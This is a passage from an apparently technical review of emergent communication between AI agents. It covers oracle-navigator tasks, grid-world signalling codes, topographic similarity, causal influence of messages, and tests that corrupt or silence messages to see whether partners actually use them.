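The Find-Goal location probe, run on CoMON with each building divided into five regions, could score at chance even if the oracle's messages always gave the goal's direction perfectly. If the navigator were equally likely to face any way, wherever it and the goal were, a goal in the north-east corner would be ahead, behind, left or right equally often, and so would a goal anywhere else. The direction would therefore carry zero bits about the goal's region.

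Real messages might do slightly better because they also reflect distance, and a distant goal is less likely to be in the middle of a small building. Navigators also tend to face along corridors. But the approach cue that could help a Find-Goal probe would be much weaker here. Find-Goal agents move without turning, so "left" is the same grid direction for all of them.

The messages could therefore carry information from beyond the navigator's view even if the probe scored low, since the oracle takes the goal's position from a map of the whole building. To test for this, a researcher could give one probe the message along with the navigator's position and heading, and give another only the position and heading. Any advantage for the first probe would come from the message. It would show that a reader who knows where the navigator is can use the message to locate the goal, but not that either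 agent represents the goal in absolute coordinates.

Researchers also have to consider whether messages describe places or give instructions. In the grid worlds of *Learning to cooperate* (2020), some signals resemble route directions. Patel and colleagues checked whether the oracle's messages gave the best next action and found no strong sign that they did, though they report no scores.

### When the navigator can see the goal

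The navigator moved forward 63% of the time after the oracle sent the symbol for a goal farther ahead, and 44% of the time after the symbol for a goal behind. Patel and colleagues take this as positive listening, meaning that the messages influence what the receiver does. But the goal's position affects both the symbol and the camera image, so the navigator might have behaved much the same without the message.

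The navigator declared the goal found more often after the symbol for "behind" (0.8% of actions) than after the one for "close, in front" (0.3%), which doesn't fit the simple reading of the symbols. Perhaps it often walked right up to a cylinder, or slightly past it, before declaring it found.

Patel and colleagues then had the oracle send random messages at test time whenever the navigator could see the goal, which made no difference to overall performance. In a separate test, they put a false goal in the building without adding it to the oracle's map, and the share of goals found dropped to 29%. They conclude that the navigator ignores the oracle once it can see the goal.

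The false-goal result supports this, because a navigator that relied on the messages would have walked past the false goal. Success weighted by route length fell even further, to 7%. If these were one-goal episodes, the shortest route in successful episodes was on average about a quarter as long as the route taken, compared with about four-fifths with ordinary structured messages. The false goal apparently delayed the navigator even when it eventually found the real one.

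The random-message result is more surprising, because the oracle used two of its three symbols mainly for goals within the camera's field of view. Patel and colleagues suggest that precise information may be more useful when the goal is in front. A goal within the field of view can still be hidden from the navigator by a wall, and the distinction between near and far could be useful in those cases.

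The oracle's messages had the same distribution whether or not the goal was visible. A probe could therefore read the goal's direction from messages that the navigator was ignoring.

### A partner closer to the goal

*Early to Share, Late to Save* (Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam, 2026) also pairs agents with different knowledge, but studies how similar their internal states become. Two agents follow the same written instructions through a building. The main agent walks the whole route, while its partner starts halfway and so sees the area around the goal sooner. Each message contains 512 numbers that summarise the sender's view in light of the instructions, and each agent can send at most three messages per episode.

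A small network called a gate decides when an agent sends a message. Gupta and colleagues trained it on episodes without messages, using the steps where one agent chose the wrong action and its partner chose the right one. The gate sent most messages in the first three steps, when the agents were more confident, although the researchers had expected agents to communicate when uncertain.

To explain this, Gupta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two agents' hidden states, the vectors in which each agent stores its memory of the episode. They subtracted the similarity without communication and added up the differences over the episode. In unfamiliar buildings, the results were:

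| When agents sent messages | Total gain in similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Never | +0.016 |
| When most uncertain | +0.017 |
| At random steps | +0.020 |
| When the gate chose | +0.072 |
| At every step until the limit | +0.078 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents use early messages to synchronise their internal states. Early messages seem to have a lasting effect on similarity, but the gate did no better than sending messages as early as possible. The first row compares silence with silence, so it should be zero. About 0.016 of every gain may therefore have nothing to do with communication.

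The extra similarity did not clearly help the agents find the goal. In unfamiliar buildings, the main agent succeeded in 8.9% of episodes with the gate and 8.7% without messages, while a single agent succeeded in 9.2%. The results varied by up to 0.4 points between training runs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the agents navigated too poorly to benefit from messages, and acknowledge that greater alignment could mean both agents had become "similarly wrong".

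Hidden states could also become more similar without either agent learning anything about the goal. Suppose the two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0, and that receiving any message adds (1, 1) to a state. The states become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.8, whatever the messages contained. Sending messages from unrelated episodes would test for this, but Gupta and colleagues report no such control and did not probe the messages for the goal's location.

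In *Does Peer Observation Help?*, Jin, Song and Wu (2026) used the same kind of task and let agents exchange records of what they had seen once the agents recognised that they had passed through the same place. This substantially improved performance for two kinds of navigator. The common place gives the agents a point of reference for combining their observations, but the researchers designed the exchange, so the agents did not have to invent a code for it.

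## Directions, foraging and language-model swarms in grid worlds

When agents choose messages from a short list of symbols, a researcher can write out the whole protocol by listing which symbol the sender uses for each goal and how the receiver responds. In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup did this for a task that resembles the oracle and navigator task but is small enough to check every case.

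### One symbol for a whole route

The world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls in one of five layouts. The sender sees the goal's location and sends a single symbol at the start of the episode, without seeing where the receiver is. The receiver always starts on the central square. At every step it observes its own location and the symbol, but it has no memory of earlier steps. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the receiver reaches the goal. The episode can end at random after any step, so shorter routes are more likely to earn the reward.

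Kajić and colleagues placed the goal on every free square in turn and recorded the sender's symbol. They then gave the receiver each symbol and recorded its preferred move from every square. Followed from the centre, these moves trace a route. In an empty room with four symbols, each symbol covered a quarter of the room, and the receiver's route passed through every square of that quarter once.

In the empty room, performance rose with each added symbol up to about eight or nine, then levelled off. Eight routes from the centre are enough to reach all 24 possible goals by a shortest path, so each symbol can stand for a route with about three goals on it. The receiver reaches the right goal by following the route, so the symbol doesn't have to identify which of the three it is. A probe trained to predict the goal's exact square from the symbol could be right for only one goal per symbol, or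 8 times in 24, even when the team was doing as well as possible.

### Several speakers

In another version, two senders both saw the goal, and each sent one of two symbols without seeing the other's. In one layout, one sender's symbols came to mean "up" and "down", and the other's came to mean "left" and "right". The senders shared only the reward, which probably explains this division. If both had distinguished only up from down, the receiver would have had two useful combinations of symbols instead of four.

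Kajić and colleagues describe this as a basic form of compositional structure, in which parts of a message have their own meanings. Each sender has the whole location, so the senders aren't pooling information. But the receiver must combine the two symbols to get the location, and a probe on one sender's symbols would find half of it.

They also trained teams with five senders and replaced one sender's symbol with a random one. The team's return fell by 28% to 88%, depending on the sender. In the worst cases, a single dominant sender divided the whole grid in half. The channel sizes imply that each sender had only two symbols, so a random replacement would match the original half the time, and one replacement per episode would reduce the average return by at most half. Drops larger than that suggest that the symbol changed from step to step, which never happened in training. Some of the loss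 may therefore come from giving the receiver unfamiliar input rather than from removing information.

### A location or an instruction?

Kajić and colleagues interpret some symbols as places ("upper left room") and others as directions ("left"). Their experiment can't separate the two, because the receiver always starts in the centre and every place has its own direction from there. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* notes the same problem in simple signalling games, where messages seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives, as the philosopher David Lewis observed in 1969.

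Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reviews a criterion that Zollman proposed in 2011. A message is indicative if it fully determines the state of the world but not the receiver's act, and imperative if it fully determines the act but not the state. By this criterion, an eight-symbol code for the empty room is imperative, since each symbol determines the route but leaves about three possible goals. A code with 24 symbols, one per goal, would be neither, because each symbol would determine both the goal and the route. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the world, since a symbol that leaves three possible goals may still determine which corner the goal is nearest.

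A better test is to change where the receiver starts. Suppose the goal is in the top left corner, and the receiver has learned to respond to the goal's symbol by going up twice and left twice from the centre. The receiver then starts in the middle of the bottom row. If the symbol works as a location, the receiver will go up four squares and left two to reach the goal, but if it works as a list of moves, the receiver will end up in the middle of the left edge.

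The receiver in this experiment has no memory, so it can't follow a list of moves. It has a preferred move for each square and symbol, so a researcher can only test whether those moves lead to the goal from squares off the usual route. The receiver had little practice on those squares during training, so a failure would be hard to interpret. Training new agents with random starting squares would make the test fairer. If the sender still couldn't see the receiver, only a code for locations would work well. If the sender could see the receiver, a researcher could keep the goal fixed and move the receiver, which would change the message if it was an instruction but not if it was a location.

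Zollman's model has one sender and two receivers that must act differently, and a grid-world task could use the same setup. With one receiver on each side of the goal, a message giving the goal's location would work for both, but "go left" would send one of them the wrong way.

Biologists have run a similar test on honeybees, which use a waggle dance to direct other bees to food. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* asks whether bees that follow a dance treat it as a flight instruction or add the food site to their memory of the landscape. Menzel and colleagues studied bees that knew one feeding site and then followed dances for another, equally far from the hive but 30 or 60 degrees to the side. According to *Navigation outside of the box*, radar tracking showed bees taking shortcuts between sites. Directions from the hive to a site don't include such a shortcut, so the bees must have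 related the two sites to each other.

### Foraging in pairs

In a more recent set of foraging games, two agents on a 5-by-5 grid must pick up a high-scoring item together. Each observes only part of the situation, so both have information to share. Each agent sends one of four symbols at every step, and episodes last five or six steps, so an agent sends a sequence of about five or six symbols. The agents have memory, and each agent knows its own coordinates because its network receives them as input. An agent that sees an item can therefore calculate the item's position on the grid by adding the item's relative position to its own coordinates.

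The researchers trained linear probes on 3,500 of these chains and tested them on 1,500 others. The probes predicted an item's row (two options), its column (five) and its score (ten ranges), all better than chance. They did better with the agents' learned vectors for the symbols than with the symbols' numbers, which makes sense because the numbering is arbitrary.

In a second game, agents could communicate only from neighbouring squares, and probes also recovered at which of six possible times an item had appeared. The researchers take this as displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not here and now.

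Episode leakage is much less of a worry than in Find-Goal, because each agent contributes only one chain per episode. However, a probe receives the complete chain, including symbols from the last steps, when the agents may already be at the item, so its score doesn't show that the partner could have learned the location in time to use it.

Like Graesser and colleagues, the researchers also paired each agent with a copy of itself, and again two agents trained only with each other failed this test while groups of three passed it:

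| How the agents trained | Similarity of chains | Success with partners | Success with a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, with each other | 0.22 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, also with copies | 0.60 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, with one another | 0.53 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Similarity here is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the chain's length. The edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one agent's chain into the other's. If the four symbols were equally common, random chains of equal length would match in about a quarter of places and so score at least 0.25. The pair in the top row scored lower and still succeeded almost every time.

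To test how agents communicate with unfamiliar partners, the researchers arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours and with copies of itself. Success fell gradually as the distance between partners grew, which is evidence that the agents partly shared a language. However, this test is easier than pairing agents from separate training runs, because all 15 agents belonged to one connected population.

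To test the effect of communication, the researchers trained new agents without a channel. They counted only episodes in which both agents saw high scores, so that neither could guess the answer from one extreme score. Agents with a channel succeeded 85% of the time. Agents without one succeeded 40% of the time if they couldn't see each other and 60% if they could, so watching a partner move replaces some of what messages provide. The comparison shows that a channel helps, but not which part of the messages helps, because the agents without a channel learned a different way of playing.

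### Topographic similarity

The foraging agents' messages had a topographic similarity of 0.31. This measure, which *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) credits to Brighton and Kirby, tests whether agents use similar messages for similar meanings. For every pair of situations i and j, the researcher calculates a distance between the meanings and a distance between the messages, and then correlates the two lists:

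topsim = ρ( d(sᵢ, sⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ) ) over all pairs i < j

Here s is a meaning, m is its message, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the distances and ignores their exact size. A score of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In a two-by-two grid with a goal in each square, the distance between two goals is the number of steps between them, and the distance between their messages is the number of symbols that differ. In code A, one symbol gives the row and the other gives the column. Code B is the same, except that the messages for the two right-hand squares are swapped.

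| Goal | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | aa | aa |
| Top right | ab | bb |
| Bottom left | ba | ba |
| Bottom right | bb | ab |

Of the six pairs of goals, four are one step apart and the two diagonal pairs are two steps apart. Tied distances each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so the four short distances each rank 2.5 and the two long ones 5.5. Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 gives −1 for each short distance and +2 for each long one.

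In code A, the diagonal pairs are also the pairs whose messages differ in both symbols, so the two lists are identical and the score is 1. In code B, the top pair and the bottom pair are the ones whose messages differ in both symbols. Multiplying the two lists pair by pair gives −2 four times and +1 twice, a total of −6. Dividing by 12, the sum of squares of either list, gives −0.5.

Both codes give every goal its own message, so a receiver that knows the code will always find the goal. The score measures how orderly a code is, not how much information it carries. Four goals are also too few for a reliable score. Of the 24 ways to assign these messages, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so a code chosen at random has a one-in-three chance of scoring 1.

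Larger codes can also be systematic and still score badly. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), one language model described objects to another in strings of eight binary symbols. Each object was a string of three letters from an alphabet of six. Encoding each letter separately would take nine symbols. Some pairs of models instead learned a code that treats the whole object as a number in base six, which fits in eight symbols because there are only 216 objects and 256 possible messages.

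If we write the letters as digits from 0 to 5, object 332 is 128 in base 6, and its message is 128 in binary, 10000000. This message differs from that of object 000 in only one symbol, although the two objects share no letters. Object 300 shares two letters with 000, but its message, 01101100, differs in four symbols.

Synonyms and free word order can also lower the score of a language with regular structure, as *Shaping Shared Languages* points out. Human languages also score well below 1. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025), one emergent language scored 0.507, within the range of the natural languages tested. *Emergent communication at scale* found no correlation between topographic similarity and how well a protocol generalised. The foraging agents' 0.31 therefore suggests some regularity, but it doesn't show how well the agents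 communicate about location.

### Which distance between meanings?

For spatial messages, the score also depends on whether the researcher measures meanings in absolute or relative terms. Suppose an agent in a corridor of nine squares sends a message in four situations:

| Agent's square | Goal's square | Direction code | Half code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | left | west |
| 2 | 3 | right | west |
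| 8 | 7 | left | east |
| 8 | 9 | right | east |

The direction code scores 1 when meaning is defined as the goal's position relative to the agent, and −0.43 when it is defined as the goal's absolute location. The half code scores −0.5 and 0.85 under the same two definitions. Each code follows a simple rule, but a researcher who used only one definition would conclude that one of the codes was disorderly. Calculating both scores is an easy way to find out which kind of meaning a protocol follows.

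Comparing scores from absolute and relative coordinates works only if the agent's position varies. If the position is fixed, changing from absolute to relative coordinates shifts every goal by the same amount and leaves the distances between goals unchanged. The senders in *Learning to cooperate* would therefore get the same score with either set of coordinates if the researcher measured relative positions from the receiver's fixed starting square.

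### Language models with labelled views

Language models can use words from the start, so nobody has to work out what their symbols mean. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) placed groups of them in a grid world with five tasks, such as surrounding a moving prey or pushing a heavy block out of an exit. They tested thirteen models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, without training them on the tasks. Newer models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now, but the way the experiment treats messages is still instructive.

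Each agent sees a five-by-five patch of the grid and can broadcast an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to the agents within its view, which receive it in the next round. The patch's rows and columns are labeled with their global numbers. Each agent also gets its own coordinates, and the prompt tells agents to use global coordinates. One agent wrote, "At (4,5) pushing LEFT on B at (3,5)", where B is the block.

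An agent therefore only has to copy an absolute location from its input to include it in a message. The message can still give a partner information about something outside the partner's view, which is transfer, but this isn't evidence of conversion. A researcher could test for conversion by giving each agent a coordinate system with a different, private origin. "Prey at (4,5)" would then mean different squares to different agents, and they would have to find a common landmark before they could use one another's coordinates.

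Ruan and colleagues measured the share of messages with a question mark, the share of characters that were digits, the average and variation in message length, and the similarity of messages sent in the same round. Unlike protocol symmetry, this last measure compares messages from agents with different views. They then correlated each of these measures, along with measures of movement, with the team's score. They didn't check whether the locations in messages were correct.

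They conclude that physical coordination predicted success better than the content of messages did, which holds in three of the five tasks. In the other two, the strongest correlate of the score was a feature of the messages. It was the share of digits in the prey task, and message length in a task where agents had to switch a light on and off together. These correlations don't show that messages caused success or failure, since models that differ in skill probably also differ in how they write.

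The share of digits is also a crude sign of location, because agents use digits for other things, such as the number of partners they need for a push. And a message can contain a correct location and still be useless. In Ruan and colleagues' example, the block fills columns 2 to 5 of row 3, and several agents stand directly below it in row 4. They announce their coordinates correctly and agree to push left. Under the rules in their prompt, an agent has to be on the block's right to push it left, so that push would miss the block.

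To estimate how much agents relied on messages, Ruan and colleagues trained a random forest to predict each agent's action from its view and the messages it had received. They then shuffled one kind of input at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse. In several tasks, shuffling messages worsened the predictions more than shuffling views did. However, they converted both messages and views into vectors with a network designed for sentences, which may capture a written message much better than a grid of symbols. They also shuffled only the forest's inputs, not the messages the agents received, so the experiment can't show that the agents would have acted differently if their messages had been altered.

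## A hazard only the partner can see: information present, information used

Agents can send informative messages that their partners don't use. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose messages revealed what each agent was about to do, but their partners ignored the messages almost entirely.

### Signalling and listening

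Lowe and colleagues distinguish two parts of communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a message of zeros would. Probes and similarity measures test only for signalling.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. The researcher holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. If the receiver observes o, the influence in that situation is

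Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | o, m) log [ p(a | o, m) / p(a | o) ]

p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m, and p(a | o, m) is the probability that the receiver then takes action a. The last term, p(a | o), is the average of p(a | o, m) over all messages, weighted by p(m). The researcher averages the result over many situations.

Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, and its partner is equally likely to send "left" or "right". If the robot follows the message nine times out of ten, each corridor has an average probability of 0.5, and the influence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. The influence would be 1 bit if the robot always followed the message and 0 if it ignored the message.

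A simpler measure, instantaneous coordination, counts how often each message precedes each action across all episodes. It would miss a receiver that responds to the same message by going left in half the situations and right in the other half, because the two responses cancel out. Causal influence detects such a receiver because it treats each situation separately.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. The formula above doesn't quite support this, since it covers only the receiver's next action, and a receiver could remember a message and act on it ten steps later. The formula also gives zero whenever the sender has only one possible message in each situation. That message then has probability 1, so p(a | o, m) equals p(a | o) even if the receiver obeys every message.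 A researcher can avoid this second problem by weighting messages by how common they are across all situations.

### Agents that signal unheard

In Lowe and colleagues' games, two agents each choose an action, and each has a table that gives its reward for every combination of choices. Before acting, each agent sends the other a symbol. Both agents see both tables, which change at random every round.

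After training, the agents' messages predicted their senders' next actions. The mutual information between the two was 0.20 to 0.54, in units where 0.69 is one bit, compared with less than 0.02 for random messages. But the receivers hardly reacted. In games with two actions per agent, the average causal influence was only 0.022 above its minimum, and in the larger games it was closer still. (The published minimum is the logarithm of the number of messages, although the formula's minimum is zero, so the published values seem to include a constant.)

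Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with scrambled messages, so that no agent ever received what its partner had sent. The messages predicted their senders' actions about as well as before:

| Information in messages about the sender's next action | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
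| Untrained message layer | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each agent's messages were related to its actions because it computed both from the same hidden layers. To act well, a network has to represent situations differently when they call for different actions, so even a message layer with random weights tends to produce different messages for different actions. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network to compute the messages, most of the relationship disappeared.

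Messages about a goal could reveal its location in the same way. A network that computes the goal's direction to move towards it will have that direction in its hidden layers. Any message produced from those layers is likely to reveal the direction, whether or not a partner uses it.

The receivers also had little reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues trained a network to predict the partner's action, and it did about as well without the partner's message as with it, because the reward tables already gave the same information. A good test of listening therefore needs a fact that the receiver can get only from the message.

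### A scout and a navigator

In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) built such a test with two simulated robots in a walled arena. A barrier with two corridors divides the arena, and in each episode a hazardous slab lies in one corridor, chosen at random. One robot, the navigator, has to reach a goal on the far side and loses reward if it crosses the slab. The other, the scout, stands still where it can see which corridor has the slab.

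Wang and colleagues checked that the navigator couldn't see the slab when it had to choose. They rendered its camera view at both decision points with the slab in either corridor, and none of the 262,144 pixels showed the slab. The view from the scout's post had 89,475 slab pixels. An earlier layout had left ten slab pixels in the navigator's view, and a network might have learned to use them.

A network called an encoder compresses the scout's camera image into 64 numbers, which the scout sends to the navigator. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder beforehand on 204,800 images from robots moving at random, mainly by having it predict the compressed form of the next image from the current image and the robot's action. They then froze it and gave both robots the same copy. The code is not emergent in the usual sense, because reward never affects what the scout sends. Only the navigator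 learns, by trying to earn reward using the messages without being told what they mean.

The compressed image describes the world from where the scout stands. If it shows the slab two metres west of the scout, the navigator can't place the slab without knowing where the scout is. Each message therefore also includes two numbers that give the scout's position relative to the navigator. If the scout is three metres east and one metre north of the navigator, the slab is one metre east and one metre north of the navigator.

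Wang and colleagues added these numbers after finding that the images were spatially unusable without them. As in CoMON, the designers' program supplies part of the conversion between frames of reference. In this task, though, the navigator could probably manage without the numbers. The scout doesn't move, so the navigator only has to learn which kind of image goes with which corridor.

### Changing only the content

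Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of message, keeping the delay, the navigator's network and the amount of training the same to isolate the effect of content. Every message had 66 numbers, padded with zeros where necessary, except the raw image, which was 186 times longer. The part of the navigator that chose a corridor received only the message. A separate controller, which couldn't read the message, then drove the robot using the camera.

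| Content of the message | Clear corridor chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Compressed image | 99.7% |
| Prediction of the next compressed image | 99.5% |
| True bit (which corridor is blocked) | 98.8% |
| Raw image | 81.9% |
| Empty | 49.6% |
| Scout's position | 48.4% |
| Scout's position and planned path | 47.7% |

The compressed image isn't better than the true bit. Both messages reached 100% when the navigators always took their preferred corridor, whereas these scores include some random choices left over from training. The raw image's average is low because one of its three training runs stayed at chance. The position results were predictable, since a scout that never moves has the same position whichever corridor is blocked. With a moving scout, position might be informative.

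This is strong evidence of transfer, but only of a single bit. Before freezing the encoder, Wang and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether its output revealed that a hazard was in view. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 85.7% of the time. On a scale where that baseline is 0 and a perfect probe is 1, the probe scores only 0.55.

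The navigators could do better than the probe because their task was easier. The encoder's training images came from random places in the arena, and if the probe's images did too, the slab would often have been small or partly hidden. From the scout's post, the slab can fill a third of the view. Little else changes there between episodes, so the navigators have only two kinds of message to tell apart. An untrained encoder might separate them just as well, but Wang and colleagues don't report that control.

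A test with a real robot's camera shows that low probe accuracy can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues retrained the encoder for this camera and fitted a new probe on simulated images. On real images, the probe's balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 50%, no better than chance. Yet given one image with the slab and one without, the probe scored the first higher about 96% of the time. The information was present, but the probe's cut-off was in the wrong place. After they refitted the probe on 53 real images, it was right in all 102 live tests. The robot did not drive in these tests, so they measure only what the code contains.

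### Corrupting the messages

Wang and colleagues then took trained navigators and corrupted their messages in four ways:

| Message at test time | Trained on compressed images | Trained on the true bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Content set to zero | 50.7% | 54.7% |
| Whole message set to zero | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Real message from another environment | 49.2% | 54.7% |
| Random noise of similar size | 45.8% | 55.5% |

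The first column of scores averages three navigators. In all the corrupted conditions, individual navigators chose the clear corridor 41% to 56% of the time, which is roughly chance.

The message from another environment provides the best evidence. A navigator might fail on zeros or noise just because it has never received such input, but a real message is a familiar kind of input with the wrong content. A stricter test would use only messages from episodes in which the other corridor was blocked. A navigator that follows its messages should then choose the blocked corridor almost every time, instead of half the time.

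Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment in a grid world, where robots move one square at a time. Twelve navigators learned to solve the task there, and corrupting the messages made ten of them fail. The other two did as well as before, because they had learned to look for the slab themselves and take the other route if they saw it. Both of their teams succeeded, and a probe could still have found the hazard in their scouts' messages, but these navigators did not need the messages.

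### When even the true answer doesn't help

In the design described above, the navigator chooses a corridor once per episode. Wang and colleagues arrived at this design after six failures with earlier versions, in which the navigator steered by setting its velocity ten times a second. They varied the penalty for hitting the slab, the discount factor, the starting positions and the arena layout, but every navigator settled on one corridor and took it regardless of where the slab was.

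Linear probes recovered the hazard from the scout's code, and the messages arrived intact, so the information was available throughout. Wang and colleagues then replaced the code with the true bit, but this did not help either. In two runs, the navigators chose the clear corridor 44% and 53% of the time, compared with 51% without a message.

The problem was that the navigator never tried the other corridor. An agent that learns from reward has to try different actions and compare the results, and this navigator varied its actions only by adding random noise to its commands. The centres of the corridors were 1.25 metres to either side of its starting point. It could move sideways by at most 5 centimetres per step and had about 30 steps before the barrier, so it needed an average sideways command of 0.833, where 1 is the maximum. But noise that changes independently at every step mostly cancels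 out. With a standard deviation of 0.601 per step, the necessary average is

0.833 × √30 / 0.601 ≈ 7.6

standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. In 128 test episodes with slightly less noise than in training, the navigator never entered the other corridor. Adding much more noise got it there occasionally but ruined its driving.

In a grid world, a single move can send a robot toward either corridor, so training includes many examples of both. Choosing the corridor once per episode has the same effect. When Wang and colleagues let the navigator choose again at every step, it took the clear corridor only 76.8% of the time.

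The failed runs also show that a message can have high causal influence without informing the decision it should. In the version with the true bit, flipping the bit shifted the navigator's average sideways command by 2.69 standard deviations and reduced its success in reaching the goal from 100% to 41%. This navigator was listening by Lowe and colleagues' definition, yet it took the same corridor in every episode, whatever the bit was. It had learned to use the message to control how it moved along the corridor, but not to choose one. Researchers therefore have to measure how messages affect the specific decision that the fact should change.

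### Silencing messages in other tasks

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) reports a test in which messages were blocked between agents that had other information to rely on. Two agents on a six-by-six grid must stand on two different goals. Each sends one bit per step, and they learn from reward what the bits mean. In the first version, both agents see the whole grid, so the bits can only help them agree on who goes where.

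After training, the agents acted differently depending on the message they had just received. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. Over all five actions, the message carried about 0.025 bits of information about the agent's next move, if both messages are equally common. As in CoMON, the message may not have caused even this small difference, because both agents see the same grid.

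*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example without this problem. In a pursuit task, one agent found the prey and broadcast a message, and one step later a partner turned round to approach the prey. The partner cannot see anything, so its own view could not have caused the turn. But a single episode doesn't show how often the partner would have turned without the message.

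Hill and colleagues also tested the effect of messages directly by replacing every message with 0. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and the average episode grew from 4.39 to 4.43 steps. In a second version, where agents could see only three squares away, success fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively use their messages, but this is weak evidence. They don't give the number of test episodes, and if episodes are independent, it would take about 12,000 per condition for the first drop to reach two standard errors and about 6,400 for the second. But the test may also understate the effect, since any message that was already 0 stayed the same.

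Training agents without a channel gave a very different result. On a ten-by-ten grid, agents that learned with one-bit messages succeeded 30.8% of the time, and agents that learned without messages 0.0%. This gap doesn't measure only the value of the information, because the agents without messages had apparently learned to do worse than random movement. By a rough calculation, two agents moving at random would stand on both goals at some point in about 3% of episodes.

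Hill and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent sees only its teammate's goal. These agents needed to communicate but failed to learn how.

*RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got agents to communicate in a similar task by constructing the code for them. In its ring tasks, only an agent's predecessor knows the agent's goal, and the predecessor can send one of four symbols per step. *RAVEN* uses a teacher network, which has every agent's information, to estimate how good each action would be for the receiver. It groups the sender's situations into the four symbols that best preserve the differences in these estimates, then freezes the sender before training the receivers.

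When they removed the messages at test time, the agents lost the following amounts of return:

| Return lost without messages | 3 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEN | 6.44 | 4.64 | 0.41 |
| SLIM (learned messages of the same size) | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The receivers in the smaller RAVEN rings clearly relied on their symbols, but with six agents the messages made little difference. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that messages are worth little for decisions in a ring of that size. But each agent still depends on its predecessor to know its goal, so the receivers may not have learned to use the symbols well.

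### What corruption tests can miss

Removing messages at test time can exaggerate their importance, because the agents then receive input unlike what they saw in training. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training agents from scratch without a channel. Sun and colleagues did this in a two-agent version of their task, where the average return was −19.3 without messages and −9.5 with them. But Hill and colleagues' results show that agents trained without a channel may also do badly for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

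Replacing an agent's message with one from another episode separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of receiving any message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) makes this comparison with small language models that pass each other internal states instead of text. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, messages raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, by 15.0 percentage points. Messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the right content added 6.7 points (95% interval from 0.4 to 12.5).

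On the easier GSM8K problems, messages lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.0 point compared with silence. But a message about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points, and switching to a message with the right content raised it by 5.2. The messages would have seemed hardly to matter in a test that only compared them with silence.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, because agents may rely on information that also reaches them in other ways. In Sun and colleagues' two-agent task, the goals stay the same throughout an episode, and receivers remember the last symbol they received. Sending a symbol only at the first step gave a return of −9.84, compared with −9.78 for sending one at every step. Losing almost any single message would therefore have no visible effect, even though the messages together add nearly ten points to the return.

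Agents can also learn from watching one another. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for influencing its partners' actions. The agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a partner could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside the partner's own view. If such agents also had a message channel, silencing it would leave the information in their movements intact. The effect of corrupting messages also depends on when the researcher does it, since a receiver may ignore them once it can see the goal, as the CoMON navigator did.

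Finally, removing a whole message shows that something in it mattered, but not which part. If Find-Goal agents took longer without messages, they might have been missing the goal's location or only the news that someone had found it. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) tests parts of a message separately. Sender networks watch videos of balls sliding down a ramp and bouncing, and a receiver uses their messages to judge which ball is more elastic and which has more friction. In many training runs, the agents came to use a separate symbol for each property. Setting one symbol to zero lowered accuracy by about 15% on the property it encoded and by less than 3% on the other.

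That test works because each property has its own symbol. The four numbers in a Find-Goal message may not each stand for one property, but a researcher could swap in a message from an episode that differs only in where the goal is. The sender would see the same obstacles around it and the goal on the same side, but in the opposite corner of the grid. Receivers that used the location in the message would head for that corner, while receivers that used only the news that someone had found the goal would go to the same place as without the swap.

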